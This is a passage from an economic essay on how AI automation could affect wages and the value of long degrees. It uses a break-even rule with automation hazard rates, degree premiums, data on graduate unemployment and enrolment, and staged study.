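The number of occupations AI automates at once also matters. If a tenth of workers lose their jobs, employment in the remaining occupations must grow by about 11% to absorb them. If half lose their jobs, it must double. If AI automates most office work before robots automate most manual work, former office workers would compete for manual jobs and could lower pay there too.

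The order of automation also affects how suddenly wages fall. Restrepo compares two transitions:

- If compute is scarce, firms automate the tasks that need the least of it first. Workers have time to move, and wages change gradually.
- If compute is plentiful but algorithms are missing, each breakthrough can automate a task across the economy at once. Wages may jump or drop, and they always drop when a worker's last task goes.

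If recursive self-improvement came mainly through software, it would push the economy towards the more abrupt transition, at least until demand for compute caught up. People with skills that AI could not yet match might earn unusually high pay for a while, which would make those skills look like a safer choice than they were.

High wages might also attract automation, because employers have the most reason to automate work for which they pay more than they need to. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that automation tends to target jobs that pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere. Workers who lose such jobs also lose the extra pay.

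Rapid growth could make it easier to compensate workers for these losses. If labour's share of national income halved, total labour income would take about 35 years to recover at 2% annual growth, but only seven at 10%. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues that growth of 5% to 15% a year would make compensation surprisingly manageable, but accepts that some occupations could still suffer large losses. Redistribution can replace the income of workers in those occupations without restoring demand for their skills.

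### Which kinds of demand might last

Demand for people to do physical work and set goals depends on ability, so it lasts only while they do these things better or more cheaply than machines. Demand for people to take legal responsibility or do licensed work depends on law, and a preference for human work depends on taste. Trust depends partly on ability, law and taste.

Physical work seems likely to outlast much office work, because even tasks people find easy, such as moving around a cluttered house, take a machine a great deal of computation. Faster AI research could help with the computation, but someone would still have to build, test and maintain the robots. Korinek and Suh nevertheless think that the advances behind today's AI are likely to affect manual jobs in much the same way as office jobs. If office work is automated first, the remaining demand for physical work will mostly help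 people with practical skills, and displaced office workers may crowd into those jobs.

A person has to be legally responsible for decisions, but this often takes little of their time. AEI's *The end of work not yet maybe not ever* argues that replacing whole jobs is hard because someone has to answer for decisions. But if a doctor takes five minutes to approve a treatment plan that used to take two hours to prepare, one doctor can answer for 24 times as many plans. Legislators could also make companies liable for their AI systems without requiring anyone to approve each decision. Legal responsibility will preserve many jobs only if the law requires thorough human review.

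Licensing gives stronger protection, because it can reserve work for people even when AI does it better. But it may not protect everyone in a profession. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that rules keeping a job's tasks together can save the senior job while eliminating the junior one. For example, a rule that only qualified lawyers may advise clients would not stop a firm from using AI for the research its trainees used to do. The profession could then become harder to enter.

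Protection also requires giving up more output as AI improves. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The policy prevents wages from collapsing and sacrifices little output at first, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. Voters might accept some lost output to keep human judges, but perhaps not if AI judges were demonstrably fairer.

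People often rely on trust when they lack information. Clients trust an experienced adviser partly because they can't check the advice themselves, and an AI system with a long public record could earn the same kind of trust. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse the best available treatment for a sick child because it lacked a human touch, and probably few would. Trust based on a personal relationship may last longer, and so may the wish to deal with someone who has something to lose.

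People could still prefer that a human do some kinds of work, however much AI improves. A robot could run faster than every Olympic sprinter without reducing interest in the race. The wage ceiling in Restrepo's model would not apply to such work, because the model assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and it can't when being human is part of the product. Korinek and Suh suggest priests as another example, but note that people might eventually be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

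The number of such jobs matters as much as how long they last. Under Korinek and Suh's starting values, people would have to keep about 18% of all tasks to hold wages up. In a richer economy with 20 machine-equivalents per worker, 5% would be enough. A modest human-only sector could therefore support wages across the economy, but only if most people could work in it. Sport and music tend to pay a few stars very well, so care and hospitality would have to provide most of the jobs.

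Setting goals involves knowing which questions are worth asking and knowing what we want. In the paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. AI's weak results on tests of research taste suggest that the skill of choosing questions is still scarce, though that may change. AI can't decide what we want, but customers already do that without pay whenever they place an order. Somebody also has to decide what a company or a government should aim for, but the owner of one firm could set goals for thousands of AI agents, so this work may never employ many people.

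## The value of long education

Economists have treated education as an investment since the 1950s and 1960s, when Jacob Mincer and Gary Becker developed the theory of human capital. Students give up pay now to earn more later. Yoram Ben-Porath added in 1967 that people should do most of their training while they are young, because they have longer to use it and give up less pay while they learn. In these models a skill loses value slowly, if at all. Rapid automation could instead eliminate the extra pay for a skill abruptly, at an unknown date.

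### A break-even rule

The following calculation is an illustration. Someone leaving school can start work now or study for s years. Untrained pay is 1 a year and trained pay is m, so the wage premium is m − 1. Two rates reduce the value of future pay:

- The discount rate, ρ, reflects the fact that people prefer money sooner. A payment t years away is worth e^(−ρt) today.
- The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that the premium disappears, given that it has not disappeared yet. The chance that it still exists after t years is e^(−ht).

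Studying changes a person's income only while the premium exists, because afterwards trained and untrained workers earn the same. Until then, the student loses 1 a year during the course and gains m − 1 a year after it. Multiplying each year's loss or gain by e^(−(ρ+h)t) and adding up gives:

cost = (1 − e^(−(ρ+h)s)) / (ρ+h)

benefit = (m − 1) · e^(−(ρ+h)s) / (ρ+h)

The two are equal when m = e^((ρ+h)s), so trained pay must be at least this multiple of untrained pay for the course to be worth taking. When h is zero, this is the formula Mincer derived in 1958.

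The rule assumes a career so long that retirement hardly matters, no tuition and no earnings during study. It also assumes that students are free to leave as soon as the premium ends, and then earn what they would have earned without studying. With a discount rate of 3%, the required premiums are:

| Hazard rate | Four years of study | Ten years of study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 35% |
| 5% a year | 38% | 123% |
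| 20% a year | 151% | About 900% |
| Even chance of 5% or 20% | 56% | 178% |

At a hazard of 5% a year, the premium has an even chance of disappearing within 14 years. At 20%, it has an even chance of disappearing within three and a half years. The expert panel gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, which implies a hazard of about 2% if the premium ends when AGI arrives. Kokotajlo expects mass unemployment from 2028 to 2030, which would imply a hazard of 20% or more.

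The last row of the table averages the costs and benefits of the two cases, because the student will face a hazard of either 5% or 20%. In the slow case, the student gives up the equivalent of 3.4 years' untrained pay and collects the premium for the equivalent of 9.1 years. In the fast case, the student collects the premium for the equivalent of only 1.7 years but also gives up less, 2.6 years' pay, because the premium often disappears before graduation and the student goes to work. Adding the two cases gives 6.0 years of lost pay against 10.8 years of premium, so a four-year course needs a premium of 6.0/10.8, or 56%. Averaging the hazards to 12.5% instead would overstate the required premium, at 86%.

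Accounting for retirement changes the threshold much only when the hazard is low. If the person stops work 45 years after leaving school, the four-year threshold rises from 13% to 18% with no hazard, but only from 38% to 39% with a hazard of 5%.

The timing of the risk matters more. Suppose the premium is safe for four years and then faces a hazard of 20% a year, so that it lasts nine years on average. A four-year course then needs a premium of 98%, compared with 76% under a constant hazard with the same average. When the risk is delayed, the student always pays the full cost of the course, and automation can only take away the years that would have repaid it. Anyone who expects AI to leave a profession unharmed for some years and then take it over quickly should therefore use a stricter threshold than the table gives.

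### Tuition, debt and savings

The required premium rises in proportion to the total cost of education, including tuition. Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimate in *Is College Still Worth It?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) that an average American student pays about $30,000 for four years after grants and gives up about $150,000 in wages. Adding tuition to the lost wages therefore raises the cost, and every required premium, by a fifth. Abel and Deitz also consider a student who pays $112,000.

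| Tuition for four years | Hazard 0 | Hazard 5% | Hazard 20% | Even chance of 5% or 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 38% | 151% | 56% |
| $30,000 | 15% | 45% | 181% | 67% |
| $112,000 | 22% | 66% | 264% | 98% |

Borrowing the money doesn't change these figures if the interest rate equals the discount rate, but the debt remains even if the premium disappears. Repaying $30,000 over ten years at 6% interest takes about $4,000 a year, which is 5% of an $80,000 salary but 8.5% of a $47,000 one. If repayments depend on income, the lender takes on part of this risk.

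Lower pay for untrained workers makes study more attractive, since students then give up less. New York Fed economists reported in Liberty Street Economics' *Delaying College During the Pandemic Can Be Costly* that the return to college rose during the pandemic, largely because the wages students gave up had fallen. If trained workers earn 1.63 times as much as untrained ones, a four-year course is worthwhile up to a hazard of about 9%. If AI cuts untrained pay by a fifth and trained pay stays the same, that limit rises to 15%. But AI might instead raise the pay of people who do physical work. If untrained pay rises by a fifth, the limit drops to 5%.

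The wish to save early is a reason to study less. Some people expect wages to collapse while the owners of capital do well, as in several of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, and want to build up savings first. If automation arrives four years after they leave school, those who went to work will have earned about $150,000, while those who kept studying will have earned nothing and may owe money. Studying therefore leaves people with less saved if wages collapse, which is when they would most need savings. The break-even rule leaves this out because it values a dollar equally for rich and poor people.

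*Education Pays 2026*, a College Board report (Pender, Ma and colleagues, 2026), estimates that a typical graduate who starts college at 18, receives no grants and borrows the full cost of tuition and books catches up with a high-school graduate's total earnings by age 34. Someone who mainly wanted to have as much money as possible by 30 would do better to start work at once. But rapid automation could also make everyone richer, for example through public payments, and savings would then matter less.

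### What degrees pay now

The table applies the rule to 2025 median weekly pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*. The premiums are relative to workers with only a high-school diploma, who earned $966 a week. The last column shows the highest hazard at which the rule still favours the course, assuming no tuition and no pay during study. The years are typical for the United States and are counted from the end of high school.

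| Qualification | Years | Premium | Highest hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate degree | 2 | 17% | 5% |
| Bachelor's degree | 4 | 63% | 9% |
| Master's degree | 6 | 94% | 8% |
| Professional degree, law | 7 | 137% | 9% |
| Professional degree, medicine | 8 | 137% | 8% |
| Doctorate | 10 | 139% | 6% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports one figure for all professional degrees, so the same premium appears for law and medicine. The medical row also stops at the end of medical school.

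All of these qualifications are worthwhile at a hazard of 2%, and none are at 20%. If the hazard is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, a bachelor's degree passes the 56% threshold that applies without tuition but falls slightly short of the 67% required with average tuition.

Abel and Deitz provide a more realistic version of the same test. They estimate that a bachelor's degree returned 12.5% a year in 2024, accounting for tuition, retirement and the rise in graduates' pay with age. This is an internal rate of return, the discount rate at which costs and benefits balance. Because the rule depends only on the sum of ρ and h, the highest tolerable hazard is roughly the return minus the discount rate, or just under 9%. At that hazard, there is an even chance that the premium disappears within eight years of enrolment.

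Abel and Deitz's figure is for a typical student who graduates on time. They say that allowing for the risk of dropping out would lower the return by about 1.5 percentage points, and the tolerable hazard to about 7.5%. For the student who pays $112,000, the return is 9.2% and the tolerable hazard is about 6%. Pender and colleagues report that only 65% of full-time students who started at a four-year college in 2016 had a bachelor's degree within six years. Earnings also vary widely among those who finish. In 2024, a quarter of women with a four-year degree earned less than $51,200, and a quarter earned more than $102,200.

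Graduates might also have earned more than other people even without going to college. If only two-thirds of the 63% premium came from the degree, the tolerable hazard would fall from 9% to 6%. Abel and Deitz say that several studies have tried to correct for differences in ability and found a similar return. They consider it an open question how much of the premium reflects skill and how much reflects signalling, where a degree shows employers that a graduate is able and persistent. A degree could keep its value as a signal even after AI had taken over the skills taught in the course, provided employers still needed to choose between people.

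The case for a degree is weaker in countries with more equal pay. Dagens PS's *Högskolan ger unga svenskar 12 procent högre lön* (2026), a Swedish report on the OECD's latest comparison, gives an average pay premium for a bachelor's degree of 39% across the OECD and 15% in Sweden. With these premiums, a three-year course is worthwhile up to a hazard of 8% at the OECD average, but in Sweden the limit is below 2%, even without tuition.

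Earnings premiums also tend to grow with age. Across the OECD, people with any kind of higher education earn 38% more at ages 25 to 34 and 65% more at 45 to 54. A premium that comes mostly late in a career is more exposed to automation than the same average premium spread evenly. Swedes aged 25 to 34 earn only 7% more with a bachelor's degree than without one, and most of the financial reward for their studies is still to come, in the years that are hardest to forecast.

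Past changes in the premium took decades. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?* reports that an American with a college degree earned 39% more than one with a high-school diploma in 1980 and 79% more in 2000. The gap then stopped growing because demand for college-educated workers slowed relative to demand for others. A slow decline would be easier for students to plan for than a sudden one, but not cheaper. If the premium shrank by 5% a year, rather than facing a 5% risk of disappearing, a four-year course would need a starting premium of 42%, because the student would always pay the whole cost.

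### Medicine, law and doctorates

Someone who already has a bachelor's degree gives up a graduate's pay to study further. People with professional degrees earn a median of 45% more than those with a bachelor's, and people with doctorates 46% more. A three-year law degree that brings the typical professional premium is worthwhile up to a hazard of 9.5% without tuition, or 6% if tuition equals half the pay given up. An unpaid six-year doctorate is worthwhile only up to 3%, but most American doctoral students in the sciences receive a stipend. A stipend of half a graduate's pay raises the limit to 8%.

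Medicine takes the longest but may still do best, because doctors earn much more than the median for professional degrees and are paid during the last part of their training. Suppose a student spends four unpaid years at medical school, then four years as a hospital resident on roughly a graduate's pay, and finally earns three times as much as a graduate. Training is worthwhile up to a hazard of 14%. If annual tuition equals three-quarters of a graduate's pay, the limit falls to 10%.

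Length alone is therefore a poor guide to which training automation puts most at risk. That depends on how long the student goes without pay and how high the premium is afterwards. But these calculations overstate the gains from studying medicine and law, because people who can get into those schools would probably earn more than the median graduate even in other careers. The risk of automation also differs by profession. Licensing may protect doctors and lawyers for longer than other experts, while people with doctorates in fields where computers can check the results may face a higher risk than either.

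### Graduates looking for work

A graduate who can't find a suitable job gains little from a premium. The latest update of the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026. It was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, according to FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases, but many still work in jobs that don’t require degrees* (2026). Underemployment, the share of graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree, edged up to 42.5%, though some of those jobs pay well or lead to better ones.

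Several economists have looked for AI's effect on these figures and found little. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to that of older graduates or young workers without a degree. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. The study can miss effects that appear in only a few occupations, such as those in the payroll data on young workers in exposed jobs.

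Other explanations fit the earlier rise at least as well. New York Fed researchers attribute 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for Youth Unemployment as Low-Hire, Low-Fire Job Market Continues*. Managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet, so firms may prefer experienced staff. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to low hiring across nearly all industries. The information sector, which many people consider especially exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

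These studies make it unlikely that the graduate premium has already begun to collapse. They are much weaker evidence about the hazard h, because the event it concerns hasn't happened yet, and a premium can show no decline until just before it disappears.

### Students leaving computing

Students have to judge that risk for themselves, and many have turned away from computing. Undergraduate enrolment in computer science at American four-year colleges fell by 12.4% in autumn 2026, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026). Rembert reports in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* that computing has lost 18.4% of its undergraduates and 27.1% of its graduate students over two years. The 2026 figures are preliminary and come from 46% of the institutions that normally supply data.

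AI is not the only cause. Fewer foreign students, many of whom studied computing, have been coming to American graduate schools, partly because of visa policy. Matthew Holsapple of the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects the enrolment data, also thinks students are reacting to AI and to layoffs at technology companies. He says in KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026) that students "see the rise of AI like we do."

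Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6% in autumn 2026, and enrolment in engineering and in health professions each rose by more than 6%, so students have not turned against higher education in general. But shorter courses have grown faster than long ones. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring Enrollment* (2026) reported 10.2% more students on certificate programmes than a year earlier, 1.0% more on bachelor's programmes and almost no change in doctorates. Master's enrolment was already falling in the spring and was down by 3.7% in the autumn.

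Leaving computing may not be wise. In 2024, recent computer science graduates had an unemployment rate of 7%, among the highest of any subject, but their median early-career pay, $87,000, was the highest. An extra three percentage points of unemployment lowers a graduate's expected pay by about 3%, far less than the difference in pay between computing and most other subjects. Students who leave must either expect the job market to get much worse or doubt that they would get a typical computing job. If demand for programmers holds up, those who stay will face less competition when they graduate in 2030.

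Colleges can also misread the job market. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models a planner who divides teaching time between two skills, expecting today's wages to last. AI makes one of the skills easier to teach, so the planner gives it more time as AI improves. If AI also lowers the wage for that skill, students spend more time learning a skill that employers need less. Programming may be an example, since AI is good at both teaching it and doing it.

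### Young mathematicians

Doctoral students are among the people who have already invested most in long training, and those in mathematics have seen AI advance faster in their subject than in almost any other. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 mathematicians and researchers in neighbouring fields at nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Of those surveyed, 69.9% said their probability of staying in academic mathematics had decreased over the last couple of months. According to the Indian news outlet Aaj Tak, only 9% said it had increased, and 76.3% expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job.

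Almost all the responses arrived before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so opinion may have become more pessimistic since. But the survey spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal temperature check. The question recorded only the direction of change, so someone whose chance of staying had fallen from 95% to 90% counted the same as someone who had decided to leave.

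In their written answers, respondents reacted differently to the same uncertainty. One feared that a university would spend $2,000 on AI rather than $40,000 on a postdoc. Another thought it equally plausible that AI would raise demand for mathematicians, because more would be needed to keep up with it. One planned to carry on as before but be ready to change careers, and another was considering a move into AI safety.

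Some respondents also said that they did not enjoy mathematics in which AI does most of the proving, or that individual work no longer seemed to matter. According to Aaj Tak, about three-quarters felt less motivated to do research. People often accept low pay during a doctorate because they like the work. If AI makes the work less satisfying, a doctorate becomes less attractive even before any wage falls.

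### Earn now or build skill

The argument against long degrees is that AI keeps improving while a course takes as long as it ever did. In the talk published by AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan said that if AI will soon be able to replace everything people do today, perhaps the right response is to build wealth quickly before skills become irrelevant. Many people in Silicon Valley have chosen to do this, some for fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass." At a hazard of 20%, the rule supports their choice, because ten unpaid years would be worthwhile only if they led to a career that paid ten times as much as the alternative, and hardly any career does.

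Narayanan argues, to the contrary, that if AI amplifies what people can do, now is the best time to build judgement, taste and skills, especially skills that complement AI. On this view, anyone who chases money instead and is wrong about AI will have wasted their best years for learning.

This argument compares the two choices under only one of the two futures. The same illustration as before can cover both, with discounted gains and losses in years of untrained pay:

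| Training | Result at a hazard of 5% | Result at a hazard of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Four years, 63% premium | Gains 2.3 years' pay | Loses 1.5 years' pay |
| Ten years, 139% premium | Gains 0.9 years' pay | Loses 3.3 years' pay |

If the two futures are equally likely, Narayanan's argument holds for the four-year course, because wrongly skipping it costs more than wrongly taking it. For ten unpaid years of study, wrongly taking them costs far more than wrongly skipping them. But Narayanan was not specifically recommending long degrees. People can also build skill at work while earning, and the case for doing that remains strong under either hazard.

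Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, feels "quite confident" that AI will very soon far surpass what professional mathematicians do now. He still advises anxious students to keep learning and improving themselves, because nobody knows how the world will turn out. That is good general advice, but it doesn't settle whether to spend six years on a doctorate.

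### Education for other reasons

Many people study for reasons that have little to do with pay. Several mathematicians told Understanding AI that AI could change which goals people should pursue in mathematics but not why they might want to do mathematics. Education may also make people better citizens. In the 2024 presidential election, 76% of Americans aged 25 to 44 with a bachelor's degree voted, against 42% of those with only a high-school diploma, according to Pender and colleagues. Among all adults over 25, 38% of those with a bachelor's degree volunteered in 2023, against 17% of those with only a high-school diploma. Pender and colleagues warn that education doesn't cause the whole of such differences.

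Benefits of this kind can survive automation, so the hazard doesn't reduce them. At a hazard of 20% and a premium of 63%, a student who stays for the full four years whatever happens to the premium loses the equivalent of 2.7 years' untrained pay. A lifelong benefit worth 9% of untrained pay each year would make up for the loss. With untrained pay of $47,000, that is about $4,200 a year. Some people would gladly pay this for a better understanding of the world, richer friendships and sounder judgement. Others would not, and people can't use a labour-market forecast to work out which group they are in.

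Enjoying the course also lowers the required premium. If a student values student life at half the pay they give up, every premium in the first table halves, so four years of study at a hazard of 20% require a premium of 75%.

It is less clear that these benefits require starting a long degree at 18. AI tutors could make it cheaper to learn outside a university, and if machines take over most work, people will have plenty of time to study later. The best argument for studying early is Ben-Porath's point about age, which applies to more than pay. Someone who learns to weigh evidence or enjoy mathematics at 20 has more years to benefit than someone who learns at 50. Voters may also need good judgement most while governments are still deciding how to handle AI, and governments can't postpone those decisions until people have more leisure.

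### Courses that can be left early

The rule assumes that students leave when the premium ends, so it matters whether they have a useful qualification by then. A long programme can award one only at the end, or after each of several stages.

Suppose that ten years of study bring a premium of 200%, and that the hazard is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. After four years, the student finds out which it is. If it is 20%, the student leaves because the remaining six years are not worthwhile. In the staged version, the first four years alone bring a premium of 63%. The results are again measured in years of untrained pay.

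| Programme | Hazard 5% | Hazard 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, nothing until the end | +4.3 | −2.6 | +0.9 |
| Staged, ten years in total | +4.3 | −1.5 | +1.4 |
| Staged, eleven years in total | +3.1 | −1.5 | +0.8 |
| First stage only | +2.3 | −1.5 | +0.4 |

Dividing the programme into stages is worth half a year's pay here because it reduces the loss in the fast case without giving up the gain in the slow one. But the advantage disappears if the stages make the programme a year longer. A student who has to repeat courses after moving from a community college to a university can easily lose a year.

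Existing qualifications vary in how well they work as stages. Americans who attend college but leave without a degree earn only 10% more than people who never went, so most of the reward for a bachelor's degree comes from finishing it. People with an associate degree earn 17% more, which is just enough to pay for two years of study at a hazard of 5%. OECD's *What are the earnings advantages to education?* reports the same 17% for short courses across its member countries. Where students follow the European pattern of a three-year bachelor's degree and then a master's, the bachelor's usually makes a better first stage. In Sweden, however, the first degree brings 15% and a master's or doctorate 44%, so someone who leaves after the first stage has gained little.

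Some professions let people complete long training in stages, with work in between. A nurse can qualify, earn a full salary for several years and then decide whether to train as a nurse practitioner. A medical student who leaves after three years usually has no comparable qualification. Many doctoral programmes award a master's degree to students who leave early. That degree is worth more in subjects like engineering, where employers often ask for one.

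Students can also gain information by waiting before the first stage, but New York Fed economists estimated in their work on the pandemic that a gap year cuts the return to college by a quarter. If the return fell by that much from 12.5%, the highest hazard at which a degree is still worthwhile would fall from 9% to about 6%. Starting a course they can leave may therefore be better for students than waiting, especially if tuition is low.

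For people already studying, only the remaining years count against finishing. Even at a hazard of 20%, a student with one year left needs a premium of only 26% to justify finishing, and one with two years left needs 58%. Someone could reasonably advise a school-leaver against starting a long degree but advise a final-year student to finish the same degree.

The value of staged study also depends on whether AI takes over junior or senior work first. The calculation assumes that the first-stage premium lasts as long as the final one. If firms stop hiring trainees and assistants but still pay well for fully qualified experts, the early qualifications could lose their value first. Students would then have to complete the whole programme to benefit, so staged courses would offer the least protection in professions where junior jobs are most at risk.
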